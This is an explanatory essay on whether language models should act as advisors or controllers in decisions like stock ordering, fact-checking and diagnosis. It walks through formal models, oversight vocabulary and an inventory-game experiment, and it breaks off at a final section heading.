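# Language models as advisors or controllers in human decisions

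## The possible places for a model in a decision

Large language models learn to read and write language from large amounts of text. Organisations now use them in decisions that people used to make unaided, such as which invoice to query, which patient to see first and how much stock to buy. Each organisation must choose whether the model is an advisor, which recommends while a person makes the final decision, or a controller, whose decisions take effect without a person approving each one. A model's placement is the point in a decision process at which it acts and the authority it has there.

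*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) traces the question of what machines should do back to 1951, when Fitts took up "function allocation", the division of work between people and machines according to what each does well.

### One order, five arrangements

A shop sells about 100 bottles of sunscreen a week, and its manager has to decide how many to order for next week. If she orders too few, customers will leave without any, but ordering too many would tie up money in unsold stock. The sales history is on the computer. She also knows that the council will close the road outside on Monday and fewer people will walk past, which the sales history doesn't show.

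| Arrangement | Who has the information | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can stop the order, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The manager | The manager | The manager | The manager, until she sends it |
| Model as advisor | The model has the sales data; the manager has the data, the recommendation and her own knowledge | The model | The manager | The manager; nothing goes out until she acts |
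| Selective automation | The model has data on every product; the manager looks only at the cases passed to her | The model | The model on routine cases, the manager on the rest | The manager, before sending, on her cases; on the others she can only change the sorting rule for next time |
| Model as controller with guidance | The model has the data and the manager's latest instructions; the manager checks results at intervals | The model | The model | The manager, at the next check, and only for later orders |
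| Model alone | The model | The model | The model | Nobody, short of switching the system off |

Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 in every arrangement that uses it. The arrangements differ in how the road closure can affect the order. With the model as advisor, the manager sees the forecast, considers the closure, and orders 60 instead. Replacing the model's number with her own is called an override. Under selective automation, she can do this only if the sunscreen order is sent to her for review. An order for 100 looks routine in a shop that normally sells 100, so it probably goes straight to the supplier. With the model as controller, she must have mentioned the closure beforehand as guidance, and the model must turn "expect fewer customers" into a quantity. With the model alone, the order doesn't account for the closure, and the shop has unsold sunscreen a week later.

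The advisor may still not be the best choice, because the manager might overreact to the road closure or to an unfounded hunch. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested an advisor against a controller with guidance in a stock-ordering game.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

People commonly say that any arrangement involving a person has a "human in the loop", a description that fits three of the five arrangements. Lubars and Tan use the phrase only when the AI leads and a person offers suggestions or confirmation. They use "machine in the loop" when the person leads. Baek and colleagues use "human in the loop" in almost the opposite way, for stock planning in which software recommends and an expert makes the final decision, but they also apply it to an experiment that includes a controller. A shop buying a system with "a human in the loop" can therefore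 infer very little from the phrase about what its manager will do.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest replacing the picture of a loop with the causal question of whether a decision would be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a gate. If it would, but the person could prevent or change it, the person is a switch. For example, when the manager is ill, nobody orders sunscreen if the model is an advisor, but 100 bottles arrive if it is a controller. A person whose signature is mandatory is still a gate on this test, even if they sign everything.

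Baum and Laux distinguish three roles for a person: stepping in before a decision takes effect, reviewing past decisions to adjust the system, and setting limits before the system runs. Only someone in the first role can stop or change the current order. A delay doesn't prevent this if the order has not been released, so a manager can still stop any order that is held overnight for her review. Guidance to a controller affects only future orders.

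The test also depends on what counts as "the decision". Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, and can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings in advance.

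A person who acts as a gate does not necessarily add anything. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) separates who does a piece of work from who has authority over its consequences. It counts approval as real only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and refuse. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality. The paper also points out that a model can influence a decision without formal authority over it. For example, a model that picks the three suppliers the manager gets to choose from has shaped her choice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch* (2025) also warns that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

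Organisations tend to move away from approval gates when there are many decisions to make. A shop manager can think about one sunscreen order, but not about orders for 4,000 products every Monday. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action when AI agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring approval at points chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, along with monitoring and batch review, and relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable. In the shop, this would gradually move the model from advisor towards controller, which is a good idea only if someone has measured how well it performs without the manager.

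### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer vocabulary for these roles long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied operators who remotely controlled the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles, and their ten levels of automation became the standard scale. In its later form, the scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a set time.

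At level 5 the system waits for a person's approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. Baum and Laux object that this is a change of kind, although the scale counts it as one increment like any other. They seem right, at least for anyone choosing where to place a model, because a distracted manager who would only delay an order at level 5 would let it through at level 6.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation. In the sunscreen example, these are collecting the sales and stock figures (information acquisition), forecasting demand (analysis), choosing a quantity (decision), and sending the purchase order (action). One shop might fully automate the figures and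 the forecast but leave the quantity to the manager. Another might have the manager type in the figures, then let the model choose the quantity and send the order. Both shops are partly automated, but the manager decides in the first and the model decides in the second. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A manager who used to work out orders and now approves them has a different job, and she may be worse at it.

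Supply-chain researchers draw a coarser line. In 2021, Boute and Van Mieghem distinguished human control, in which a person makes the final call on each order, from human oversight, in which the system places the orders and a person steers from time to time. Baek and colleagues treat this as the difference between their advisor and their controller. (For lawyers, "oversight" often also requires that the person be able to intervene effectively.) Conference slides by Boute (2021) set out four stages for the software that companies use to watch their supply networks: seeing events, receiving alerts, deciding based on recommendations from intelligent agents, and letting the agents run the network without human intervention. Selective automation and the controller with guidance both fall between the last two stages, where much of the practical choice now lies.

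### Seventeen roles

"Advisor" also covers many different jobs. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) collected 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model supported a human decision, leaving out systems designed to bypass people. Two researchers coded how each paper used its model, and the team identified 17 recurring roles. In some, the model gives the person an answer, such as a predicted outcome or a judgment of whether another system's output is correct. In others, it adds to or challenges the person's own view with a second opinion or a counterargument. In the role they call "implicit reasoner", the model lays out the relevant considerations and deliberately withholds a verdict. Other roles involve preparatory work, such as turning free text into data. Forty-eight of the papers combined at least two roles.

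Chappidi and colleagues tested whether the role makes any difference by giving one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same 100 radiology reports under different prompts. The task was to determine whether a report showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They removed every report containing the letters "embol", which would have revealed many answers, and picked 50 cases with a clot and 50 without. Accuracy ranged from 87%, when the prompt asked the model to judge another AI's finding of no clot, to 95%, when the finding was of a clot.

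The second-opinion role gave the most worrying result. GPT-4o caught 45 of the 50 real clots when told that a doctor had found a clot, but 40 when told that a doctor had found none. It was therefore less likely to catch a clot that the doctor had missed, which is what a second opinion is for. Its explanations had a similar problem. When asked to explain a positive finding and then a negative finding for the same report, the model cited the same "small intraluminal filling defect" in support of each, so a clinician could not have used the explanation to tell which finding was right.

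No clinicians took part, so the experiment measures how a role changes the model's advice, not what a doctor would do with that advice. It also used only one model, now old, and one wording of each role. Still, the answers changed with the role while the model and the reports stayed the same.

### What the person adds

Augmentation and complementarity both describe success when a person and a model work together, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the person alone scores *H*, the model alone scores *M*, and the two together score *T*. Augmentation means that the two together do better than the person alone (*T* > *H*). Complementarity means that they do better than both the person alone and the model alone (*T* > max(*H*, *M*)).

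Suppose the manager gets 70 out of 100 orders right on her own, the model gets 85 right on its own, and the manager gets 80 right with the model as advisor. This is augmentation, because she does better with the model than without it, but it is not complementarity, because the two together do worse than the model alone. A study that measured only the manager's results, with and without the model, would correctly find that the model helps her. That finding would be a poor reason to keep her in charge, because by this measure the shop would do better if she left the model's orders unchanged.

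The missing figure, 85, is the model-alone baseline, the model's result on the same task with no person involved. Without this baseline, a study can show that having an advisor is better than having none, but not whether the person or the model should decide.

The baseline also helps explain why the pair got five fewer orders right than the model alone. Suppose the manager replaced 8 of the model's 85 good orders with bad ones. This is underreliance, which means rejecting or weakening the model's output when it is right. Suppose she also corrected 3 of its 15 bad orders and accepted the other 12. Accepting the model's output when it is wrong is overreliance. The pair then placed 85 − 8 + 3 = 80 good orders. To beat the model, she has to correct more bad orders than she spoils good ones. If she had corrected 9 and spoiled 4, the pair would have scored 90, and there would be a case for leaving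 the decision with her.

Averages can mislead even when a study reports all three figures. Suppose two managers score 60 and 95 alone, and the model they both use scores 85. If the weaker manager copies the model and the stronger one ignores it, they score 85 and 95. Their average is now 90, which beats both the model and their earlier average of 77.5, but neither manager has beaten the higher of her own earlier score and the model's. Baek and colleagues raise this possibility and therefore define complementarity for individuals as well as for groups.

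The baseline has to come from the model's own output, before any person or other program has checked or changed it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After a separate program had checked the plans and sent the faulty ones back for revision, 88 were valid. The second figure measures the model and the checker together, so treating it as the model's own score would badly overrate the model. In the shop, the software has to save the recommended quantity before the manager edits it, or nobody can work out afterwards whether the recommendation or the edit was right.

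Even with a proper baseline, scoring orders only as right or wrong counts a few spare bottles and an empty shelf in a heatwave as equal mistakes. A manager who spoils eight cheap orders but prevents one ruinous one may well be worth having.

Researchers therefore need to answer two questions. The first is which placement gives better decisions on the same cases, with the model deciding alone as a baseline. The second is whether changing the placement affects results more than changing the model, which requires testing at least two models, each in at least two placements. If a stronger model gives the shop two more good orders in a hundred and a new placement gives it ten more, the manager should rearrange the work before she pays for the upgrade.

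## What formal models say about who should decide

Suppose the shop manager and the model each estimate how many boxes of sunscreen the shop will sell next week. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. The average squared error, called the error variance, is 4 for the manager and 1 for the model, so she typically misses by about two boxes and the model by about one. The numbers are hypothetical.

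Suppose the manager's estimate has an error variance of 4, the model's has an error variance of 1, and the two errors are independent. If she gives her own estimate a weight *w* and the model's the remaining 1 − *w*, the combined estimate has an error variance of 4*w*² + (1 − *w*)². The lowest value is 0.8, at *w* = 0.2, which is a fifth less than the model's error variance. A plain average gives 1.25, which is worse than the model alone. Including her estimate helps only if the model gets more than 60% of the weight.

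In practice the manager's and the model's errors are unlikely to be independent, since both estimates draw on the same sales history. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance becomes 1 + 3*w*², so giving the manager's estimate any weight makes the result worse. Her estimate deserves some weight only if the correlation is lower than the ratio of the model's typical error to hers, which is one half here. Knowing about the road closure helps her partly because the model lacks that information, which makes their errors less correlated.

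If the model is instead the controller, the manager tells it what she expects, and it has to turn her words into a number. If this translation adds independent noise with a variance of 4, her guidance has an error variance of 8. The best weighting (one ninth on the guidance) gives an error variance of 0.89. If she gives guidance in one week out of four, and it has no effect in the other three, the average over the four weeks is (0.89 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.97.

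| Arrangement | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 4 |
| Model alone | 1 |
| Advisor, best weighting | 0.8 |
| Advisor, plain average | 1.25 |
| Advisor, errors correlated at 0.5, best weighting | 1 |
| Advisor, errors correlated at 0.5, plain average | 1.75 |
| Controller, guidance every week | 0.89 |
| Controller, guidance one week in four | 0.97 |

With independent errors, the advisor can do better or worse than the controller. It beats the controller's 0.97 only if the manager puts between about 61% and 99% of the weight on the model. The controller's figures depend just as much on how well the model weights her guidance. If the model gave it half the weight, the error variance in that week would be 2.25.

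The example assumes that both parties' accuracy is known and constant, that one box too many costs as much as one too few, that no week affects another, and that the manager's time costs nothing. The amount of translation noise is a guess, although researchers have tried to measure such losses.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains where the correlation comes from. It assumes that the world contains many small, independent and normally distributed cues about an unknown quantity. The person and the model each see some of these cues and average the ones they see. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person also sees. As in the sunscreen example, the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size.

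They prove that the improvement from showing a person the model's output equals the value of the new information in it, minus the loss from using it badly. The value of the new information can't be negative, so a person who combines everything correctly does at least as well with the model as either would alone. Automation can at best match such a person. It does so in the sunscreen example with a correlation of 0.5, which in this framework means that the model already has every cue the manager has.

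The value of the new information a model provides can differ greatly from the model's accuracy on its own. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient before the other has given a view, the chance of disease is 6.5%, probably too low to treat. If both flag the patient, and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%, which can justify treatment.

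People often combine information incorrectly. The paper studies one such error, correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Suppose the manager knows how accurate she and the model are, but doesn't realise that their errors correlate at 0.5. She gives her own estimate 20% of the weight and expects an error variance of 0.8. The actual variance is 1.12, so the shop would do better to send the model's orders unchanged.

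Amin and colleagues calculate when this happens. Precision is one divided by the error variance. Write *h* for the person's precision, *m* for the model's and *p* for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The model alone then beats a person with correlation neglect when

2λ*m*(*p* + *m*) > *h*(*p* + *h* + *m*).

The proof is short. They write down the expected squared error of the model alone, 1/(*p* + *m*), and of the person with the model, 1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*. The second term is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two expressions gives the inequality. As the model improves, the left side grows with the square of *m* and the right side only in proportion to *m*, so the left side overtakes once and stays ahead. The crossing point is the automation threshold:

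*m* = [*h* − 2λ*p* + √((*h* − 2λ*p*)² + 8λ*h*(*p* + *h*))] / 4λ.

If the overlap is so high that the person does better without the model, the model must also outperform the person alone, which requires *m* > *h*.

In the sunscreen example, *h* is 0.25, λ is 0.25 and there is no earlier knowledge, so the threshold is about 0.68. The model's precision is 1, well above the threshold. A model exactly at the threshold would have only about two thirds of the manager's cues, but her double counting would cancel out the benefit of her extra knowledge.

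A weak model can also make a person's decisions worse if the person already has more than half of the model's cues. For example, when the overlap is 0.67 and the person's precision equals that of the earlier knowledge, the person and model together do best only if the model is between about 0.68 and 1.10 times as precise as the person. Below that range, the person should work without the model, and above it, the model should decide. If the overlap is above 0.75, combining them is never the best arrangement.

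Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if models keep improving and people's use of them doesn't. That conclusion depends on the overlap staying fixed, which they justify by supposing a better model draws more cues at random from the same pool. Developers could instead train a model on what people miss, which would lower the overlap, or an interface could separate what is new in a recommendation from what the person already knows. The paper reports no data on how large the overlap is in any real job, so the shop knows what to measure but can't yet know whether it has passed the threshold.

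### No free lunch

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that the manager can't guarantee a good result on yes-or-no decisions just by looking at how confident she and the model are in each case. They assume that both give calibrated probabilities, so that when one of them says 90%, the answer is yes 90% of the time. A fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no can do at least as well as the less accurate party, whatever the cases, only if it always follows the same party, except where the other is completely certain.

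This invented example has the same structure as their proof. The manager and the model each estimate the probability that an invoice contains a mistake, and the shop queries the invoice if the average of the two estimates is above 50%.

| Invoices | Manager | Model | Mistake? | Manager correct? | Model correct? | Average correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No | No | Yes | No |
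| 27 | 90% | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No | Yes | No | No |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The manager and the model are both perfectly calibrated, and each gets 59 of the 64 invoices right. Averaging their estimates gets 58 right, as does following whichever is more confident. Both methods fail on the six invoices without a mistake, where one estimate of the chance of a mistake is 90%, the other is 40%, and the less confident one is right every time. The manager couldn't discover this from her own track record or the model's, because each looks fine separately.

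The proof extends this to any rule that doesn't always follow the same party. For each party, such a rule must contradict that party at some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a batch of cases around that combination in which the rule does worse than the party it contradicts and no better than any other party. Mixing the batches gives a set of cases on which the rule does worse than every party.

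The exception for certainty leaves one kind of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. If the model orders 10,000 bottles of sunscreen for a shop that sells 100 a week, the manager can safely cancel the order. But being 95% sure isn't enough, because she may be right less often than that in the cases where the model disagrees with her.

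The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that collaboration usually fails. It also counts every mistake equally. Peng and colleagues point out that when the measure is squared error, averaging the probabilities is never worse than the worst party. In the sunscreen example, the plain average scored 1.25, far better than the manager's 4. An organisation that records both parties' answers and the outcomes can also learn whom to follow when they disagree. With the invoice table, the shop would get all 64 right.

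### Letting the model decide some cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) uses records of this kind to decide which cases to automate. Suppose the model gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true. If it decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see that probability. The rule is to let the model decide when its chance of being right is higher than *V*(*x*), and to pass the other cases to a person.

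One can then predict the results of untried arrangements without a theory of how people think. This requires assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability *x* that the model's message conveys, and not on the wording of the message or the mix of cases behind it.

They tested this on fact-checking in 2024. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned more for accurate answers. They could search the web, while the model, GPT-4o, could not. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the model's probability, which gave an estimate of *V*(*x*). At *x* = 0.5, where the model's probability favored neither answer, people were right 62% of the time. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the model. In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements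 each, eight under each of five arrangements. The table omits the arrangement in which people saw a simplified version of the model's probability. They did about as well with it as with the full one. The model-alone figure comes from the model's probabilities on the same database.

| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the model | 68.9% |
| People who see the model's probability | 72.3% |
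| Model alone | 73.3% |
| Selective automation, people don't see the probability | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, people see the probability | 74.9% |

The model improved people's accuracy, but they still did slightly worse than the model alone, so there was augmentation without complementarity. Selective automation beat both the advised people and the model alone. Nearly all of its advantage came from dividing the cases between people and the model, since showing people the model's probability on their share added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Switching the same model from advisor to selective automation raised accuracy by 2.6 points. These averages don't measure how many individuals gained, a number that Baek and colleagues put bounds on in their own study.

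The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the model, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the model was confident about were also easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption.

Correlation neglect doesn't seem to be why people did worse than the model, since their unaided judgments correlated only weakly with the model's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave the model's probability about the right weight but gave their own information too much. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. This error rate matters because the only arrangement that the no free lunch theorem leaves with a guarantee relies on people being right when they feel certain.

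In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be negligibly more accurate than the model alone. This estimate combines the new model's probabilities with the earlier participants' accuracy. It could overstate how accurate people would be, since the statements on which a stronger model is uncertain may also be harder for them.

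Selective automation also depends on the model being unsure in the right places, and in the week of the road closure it wouldn't be.

### Effort

The models so far take the person's information as given. But the manager may have to phone the council to learn about the road closure, and she has little reason to phone if the model's order will go out anyway. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses an employer who can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the employee will work to find out which option is best only with enough motivation. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel". In this analysis, an employer who wants the employee to do that work has reason to give the employee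 authority, to spend less on the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

The sunscreen example shows why a better model weakens the manager's motive to work. If her errors are independent of the model's and the two estimates are weighted optimally, adding her estimate lowers the error variance by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8. If the model's own error variance were 0.25, her estimate would lower it by only about 0.015, and she might reasonably stop phoning the council. But the better model alone would still be much more accurate than the worse model combined with her estimate. A shop should therefore accept a worse model to keep her alert only if she can discover something far more valuable than she does in this example.

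In the fact-checking experiment, participants who saw the model's probability spent less time on each statement and looked things up less often. Each measure was about 9% to 11% lower. Participants spent about 40% less time when the model was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort reduced accuracy only modestly. But participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, and a manager with a fixed salary and 4,000 orders to approve may reduce her effort more.

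### Advice that people only partly follow

People don't always follow an advisor's recommendations, and a recommendation that would be best if everyone followed it can be harmful if they don't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a person who follows an algorithm's recommendation with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what they have always done.

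Their main example can describe a doctor and a new treatment. The doctor's usual treatment has a value of 0.5. The algorithm recommends the new one, which is worth 0.55 if the doctor follows the advice at both steps. But the doctor isn't used to it, and someone who starts it and then returns to old habits at the second step does serious harm. A doctor who follows the advice half the time gets 0.275, about half the value of either consistent course. The advice beats the usual treatment only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time. (These values assume that each step counts half as much as the one before.)

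Following advice only some of the time can also help. If the doctor's old habit is the better way to continue the new treatment, following the advice half the time has a value of 0.775, higher than always or never following it. So whether partial adherence hurts depends on whether the person's habits suit the situations the advice leads to.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that designing advice as if people will always follow it can lead to arbitrarily worse results than having no algorithm. The remedy is to choose recommendations that account for the person's likely deviations. If the designer knows the adherence rate θ and the person's usual behaviour, the adjusted advice never does worse than that behaviour, and it does at least as well when people follow it more often. When people follow nearly all the advice, it needs no adjustment.

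In a simulation of when to repair a machine, with an operator who by habit never repaired it, unadjusted advice lost up to 13.34% of the achievable value. The loss disappeared once the operator followed the advice at least 88% of the time. The calculation assumes that deviations are unrelated to whether the advice is good, so it leaves out the benefit of a manager overriding the order because she knows about the closure.

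### When one decision leads to the next

Partial adherence does harm when one decision affects the next. For separate decisions, such as patients who arrive independently and whose treatment doesn't affect the next patient, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best recommendation is the same however often people follow it. Stock orders, however, are linked. If the manager orders three boxes too many this week, she has three to use up next week, and the model's next recommendation will be wrong if it is calculated as though she had followed the last one. Because the mistake carries over into later orders, the squared error of each order doesn't measure its full effect.

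Guidance can also carry over from week to week. If the manager's guidance stays equally good for all four weeks, the controller's average error variance is 0.89 instead of 0.97. But if the model still predicts fewer customers after the road reopens, the guidance is wrong by a fixed amount. In the sunscreen example, with the same weight of one ninth, the model would do better without the guidance once it is off by more than three boxes. The manager therefore needs a way to withdraw guidance.

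Accuracy and overlap can also change over time. A manager who sees the model's forecast every Monday may start to forecast the way it does, and her errors will then correlate more with the model's. At a correlation of 0.5, her estimates add nothing to the model's, even if they are as accurate as ever. Amin and colleagues hold the overlap fixed and leave learning over time to future work, while Agarwal and colleagues' method requires *V*(*x*) to stay the same.

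Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes setting the model's authority anew in each period. The final decision is a weighted mix of the model's recommendation and that of a trusted existing process, and the weight depends on evidence about the model's reliability as well as its reported confidence. In simulations, this method scored higher than five simpler rules when the model's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the model was persistently poor, moving straight back towards the existing process worked better. The scores measure goals that Dixon chose, so they don't show how much a real organisation would gain.

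Any such method needs to know how past decisions turned out, but the decision itself can hide this. If the manager orders 60 bottles and sells all 60, the shop never learns whether it could have sold 100. Courts have the same problem. When a judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, deal with this by randomising which cases come with a recommendation. Comparing cases with and without one shows whether the advice reduced mistakes, and the same data give a range for how well an algorithm would have done alone.

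In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk-scoring algorithm didn't significantly improve judges' bail decisions, and the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judges. The study's method treats each arrest as a separate case. If a shop randomised each week whether it got advice on its sunscreen orders, the weeks wouldn't be separate cases, because stock left over from a week with advice would affect a following week without it. A trial of such advice would have to randomise between shops, or between periods long enough for the old stock to sell.

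## An experiment that moved the model from advisor to controller

Because stock orders are linked, Baek and colleagues compare the profit from whole games rather than from single orders. Each participant manages one product over many weeks.

### The game

Every week, the player sees how much stock is on the shelf, how much is on its way, and what customers wanted in earlier weeks. She decides how much to order, deliveries arrive, customers buy, and unsold stock carries over. Customers who find an empty shelf leave without buying, but the player still learns how many there were, which real shops seldom know.

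If each sale earns *p* and each unsold item costs *h* to keep for a week, the week's profit is

*p* × units sold − *h* × units left over.

The score is total profit divided by *p* times total demand, and a game that loses money scores zero. A score of 1 requires perfect knowledge of future demand and unlimited supply, according to InventoryBench's *Leaderboard*, the public ranking that accompanies the study.

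Every arrangement in the experiment uses the same ordering algorithm, which operations researchers call a capped base-stock policy. It starts from the average *d* and the standard deviation *s* of all past weekly demand. If delivery takes *L* weeks, the algorithm plans for *L* + 1 weeks of demand and sets a target:

target = (*L* + 1)*d* + *z*√(*L* + 1) *s*.

The second term is a safety margin. The number *z* rises with *p*/(*p* + *h*), so the margin is larger when a missed sale costs a lot compared with a leftover item. The algorithm orders the target minus the stock on the shelf and in transit, up to a maximum of *d* + 1.645*s* at once.

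Suppose weekly demand averages 100 items with a standard deviation of 20, delivery takes one week, and a sale earns four times what a leftover item costs. Then *z* is 0.84 and the target is 224. If the shop has 150 items on the shelf or on the way, the algorithm orders 74.

This formula gives every past week equal weight, so it adapts slowly when demand jumps. It also can't consider that the product is a swimsuit or that the month is November. If a delivery is lost, the algorithm keeps counting the missing goods as in transit.

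The language model receives the algorithm's recommendation, a description of these weaknesses, the date and a description of the product, and then chooses a quantity. It starts fresh each week, except for short notes it can leave for later weeks, such as a note that demand has moved from about 100 to about 200. Baek and colleagues don't name the model used in the game, but it was probably Google's Gemini 3 Flash, because the game ran on the same software as their larger benchmark, whose main results come from that model.

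### Advisor against controller

In a classroom, 69 people played up to three games based on real clothing sales. In the first game, swimwear arrived immediately. In the second, a blazer took one week to arrive. In the third, each order of trousers had a 75% chance of arriving after a week and otherwise never came. Baek and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly matched the games to three modes of working, so that each person would use each mode once. Playing was voluntary and didn't affect grades. Some participants ran out of time or stopped for other reasons, leaving 187 completed games out of a possible 207.

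| Arrangement | Who decides | What the person does | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Algorithm | Nothing | 0.376 |
| Mode A | Person | Sees the algorithm's recommendation and enters an order every week | 0.466 (± 0.025) |
| Mode B | Person | Also sees the model's recommendation and reasons, and enters an order every week | 0.534 (± 0.020) |
| Mode C | Model | May write guidance every four weeks | 0.464 (± 0.018) |
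| Model with algorithm | Model | Nothing | 0.482 (± 0.007) |

In a regression that accounts for differences between people and between games, Mode B is 0.0675 higher than Mode A (standard error 0.0185), and Mode C is 0.0722 lower than Mode B (standard error 0.0177). Gaps this large would very rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.00025 and *p* = 0.00012).

Mode C scored almost the same as Mode A, in which people had no language model. On these figures, a company would have earned no more by making the model the controller, with occasional guidance, than by leaving its planners with the old algorithm. Using the model as an advisor raised the score by about seven points out of 100.

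Mode B also beat the model without a person (*p* = 0.000009), and Mode A beat the algorithm without a person (*p* = 0.0098). Mode B therefore shows complementarity, unlike the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. However, nobody in the game worked unaided, so the "person alone" in this comparison is a person with the algorithm's recommendation.

Baek and colleagues report no test of Mode C against the same model without guidance, the comparison that would show whether guidance helped. The guided model scored 0.018 lower. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, this difference is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the guidance improved the model's orders, and it may have made them slightly worse.

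### What people noticed

In Mode B, Baek and colleagues compared each person's order with the model's recommendation every week. The gap often jumped just after demand did, which suggests that people reacted to news that the model had not fully taken into account. In the trousers game, where a quarter of orders were likely to be lost, people consistently ordered more than the model recommended in the later weeks. By then, the lost goods had accumulated in the algorithm's count of stock on its way. The model sometimes detected this and sometimes just followed the algorithm.

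People's written guidance in Mode C covered the same matters. Swimwear players pointed out that demand had fallen. Blazer players explained the seasons, and one asked the model to be conservative for summer without running short in autumn. In the trousers game, one player wrote, "some orders may never arrive, make more generous orders", and another told the model to ignore stock in transit.

So at least some people in Mode C understood the problem and said so, but profits in that mode were no higher than the unguided model's, possibly in part because most of the published messages don't contain a quantity. A person who writes "make more generous orders" leaves the model to decide whether that means 10% more or twice as much, whereas the same person in Mode B would have had to type a number.

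These observations only partly explain the scores. The average override shows where people departed from the model but not whether each departure helped, and the published messages are examples the researchers selected.

Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model contribute the same kind of reasoning, and help each other because they make different mistakes. The scores fit this reading. Compared with the algorithm alone, adding a person raised the score by 0.090 and adding the model raised it by 0.106. Adding both raised it by 0.158, less than the 0.196 expected if their contributions were entirely separate. Their contributions therefore partly overlapped, much as in Amin and colleagues' theory.

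### What else changed between the modes

Besides giving the model the final say, Mode C changed how people took part. They could step in only every four weeks instead of every week, so if an order vanished just after one pause, nobody could mention it until the next. They wrote guidance in sentences instead of entering numbers, and they could skip it altogether, while a person in Mode B had to look at the stock every week to enter an order. The model's instructions in Mode B also included a second round, in which it would revise its recommendation if the person gave feedback.

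Any of these changes could account for some or all of the 0.072. The experiment compares two complete ways of working, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to authority. Further arrangements could separate the causes:

| New arrangement | Compare with | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's order goes out each week unless the person types another number | Mode B | Authority |
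| The model decides, and the person may write guidance every week | Mode C | Frequency |
| The model decides, and every four weeks the person may enter a percentage by which to raise or lower orders | Mode C | Sentences against numbers |
| The model decides, and every four weeks the person must report any missing deliveries before play continues | Mode C | Attention |

The first of these would be especially useful. If it scored as well as Mode B, a company could let the model place orders by default and keep most of the benefit, as long as people looked at the orders every week. Baek and colleagues warn that the result depends on the technology and the interface. They say stronger models, better ways of turning people's intentions into actions, or more frequent and structured guidance could shrink or even reverse the gap.

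### How many people gained

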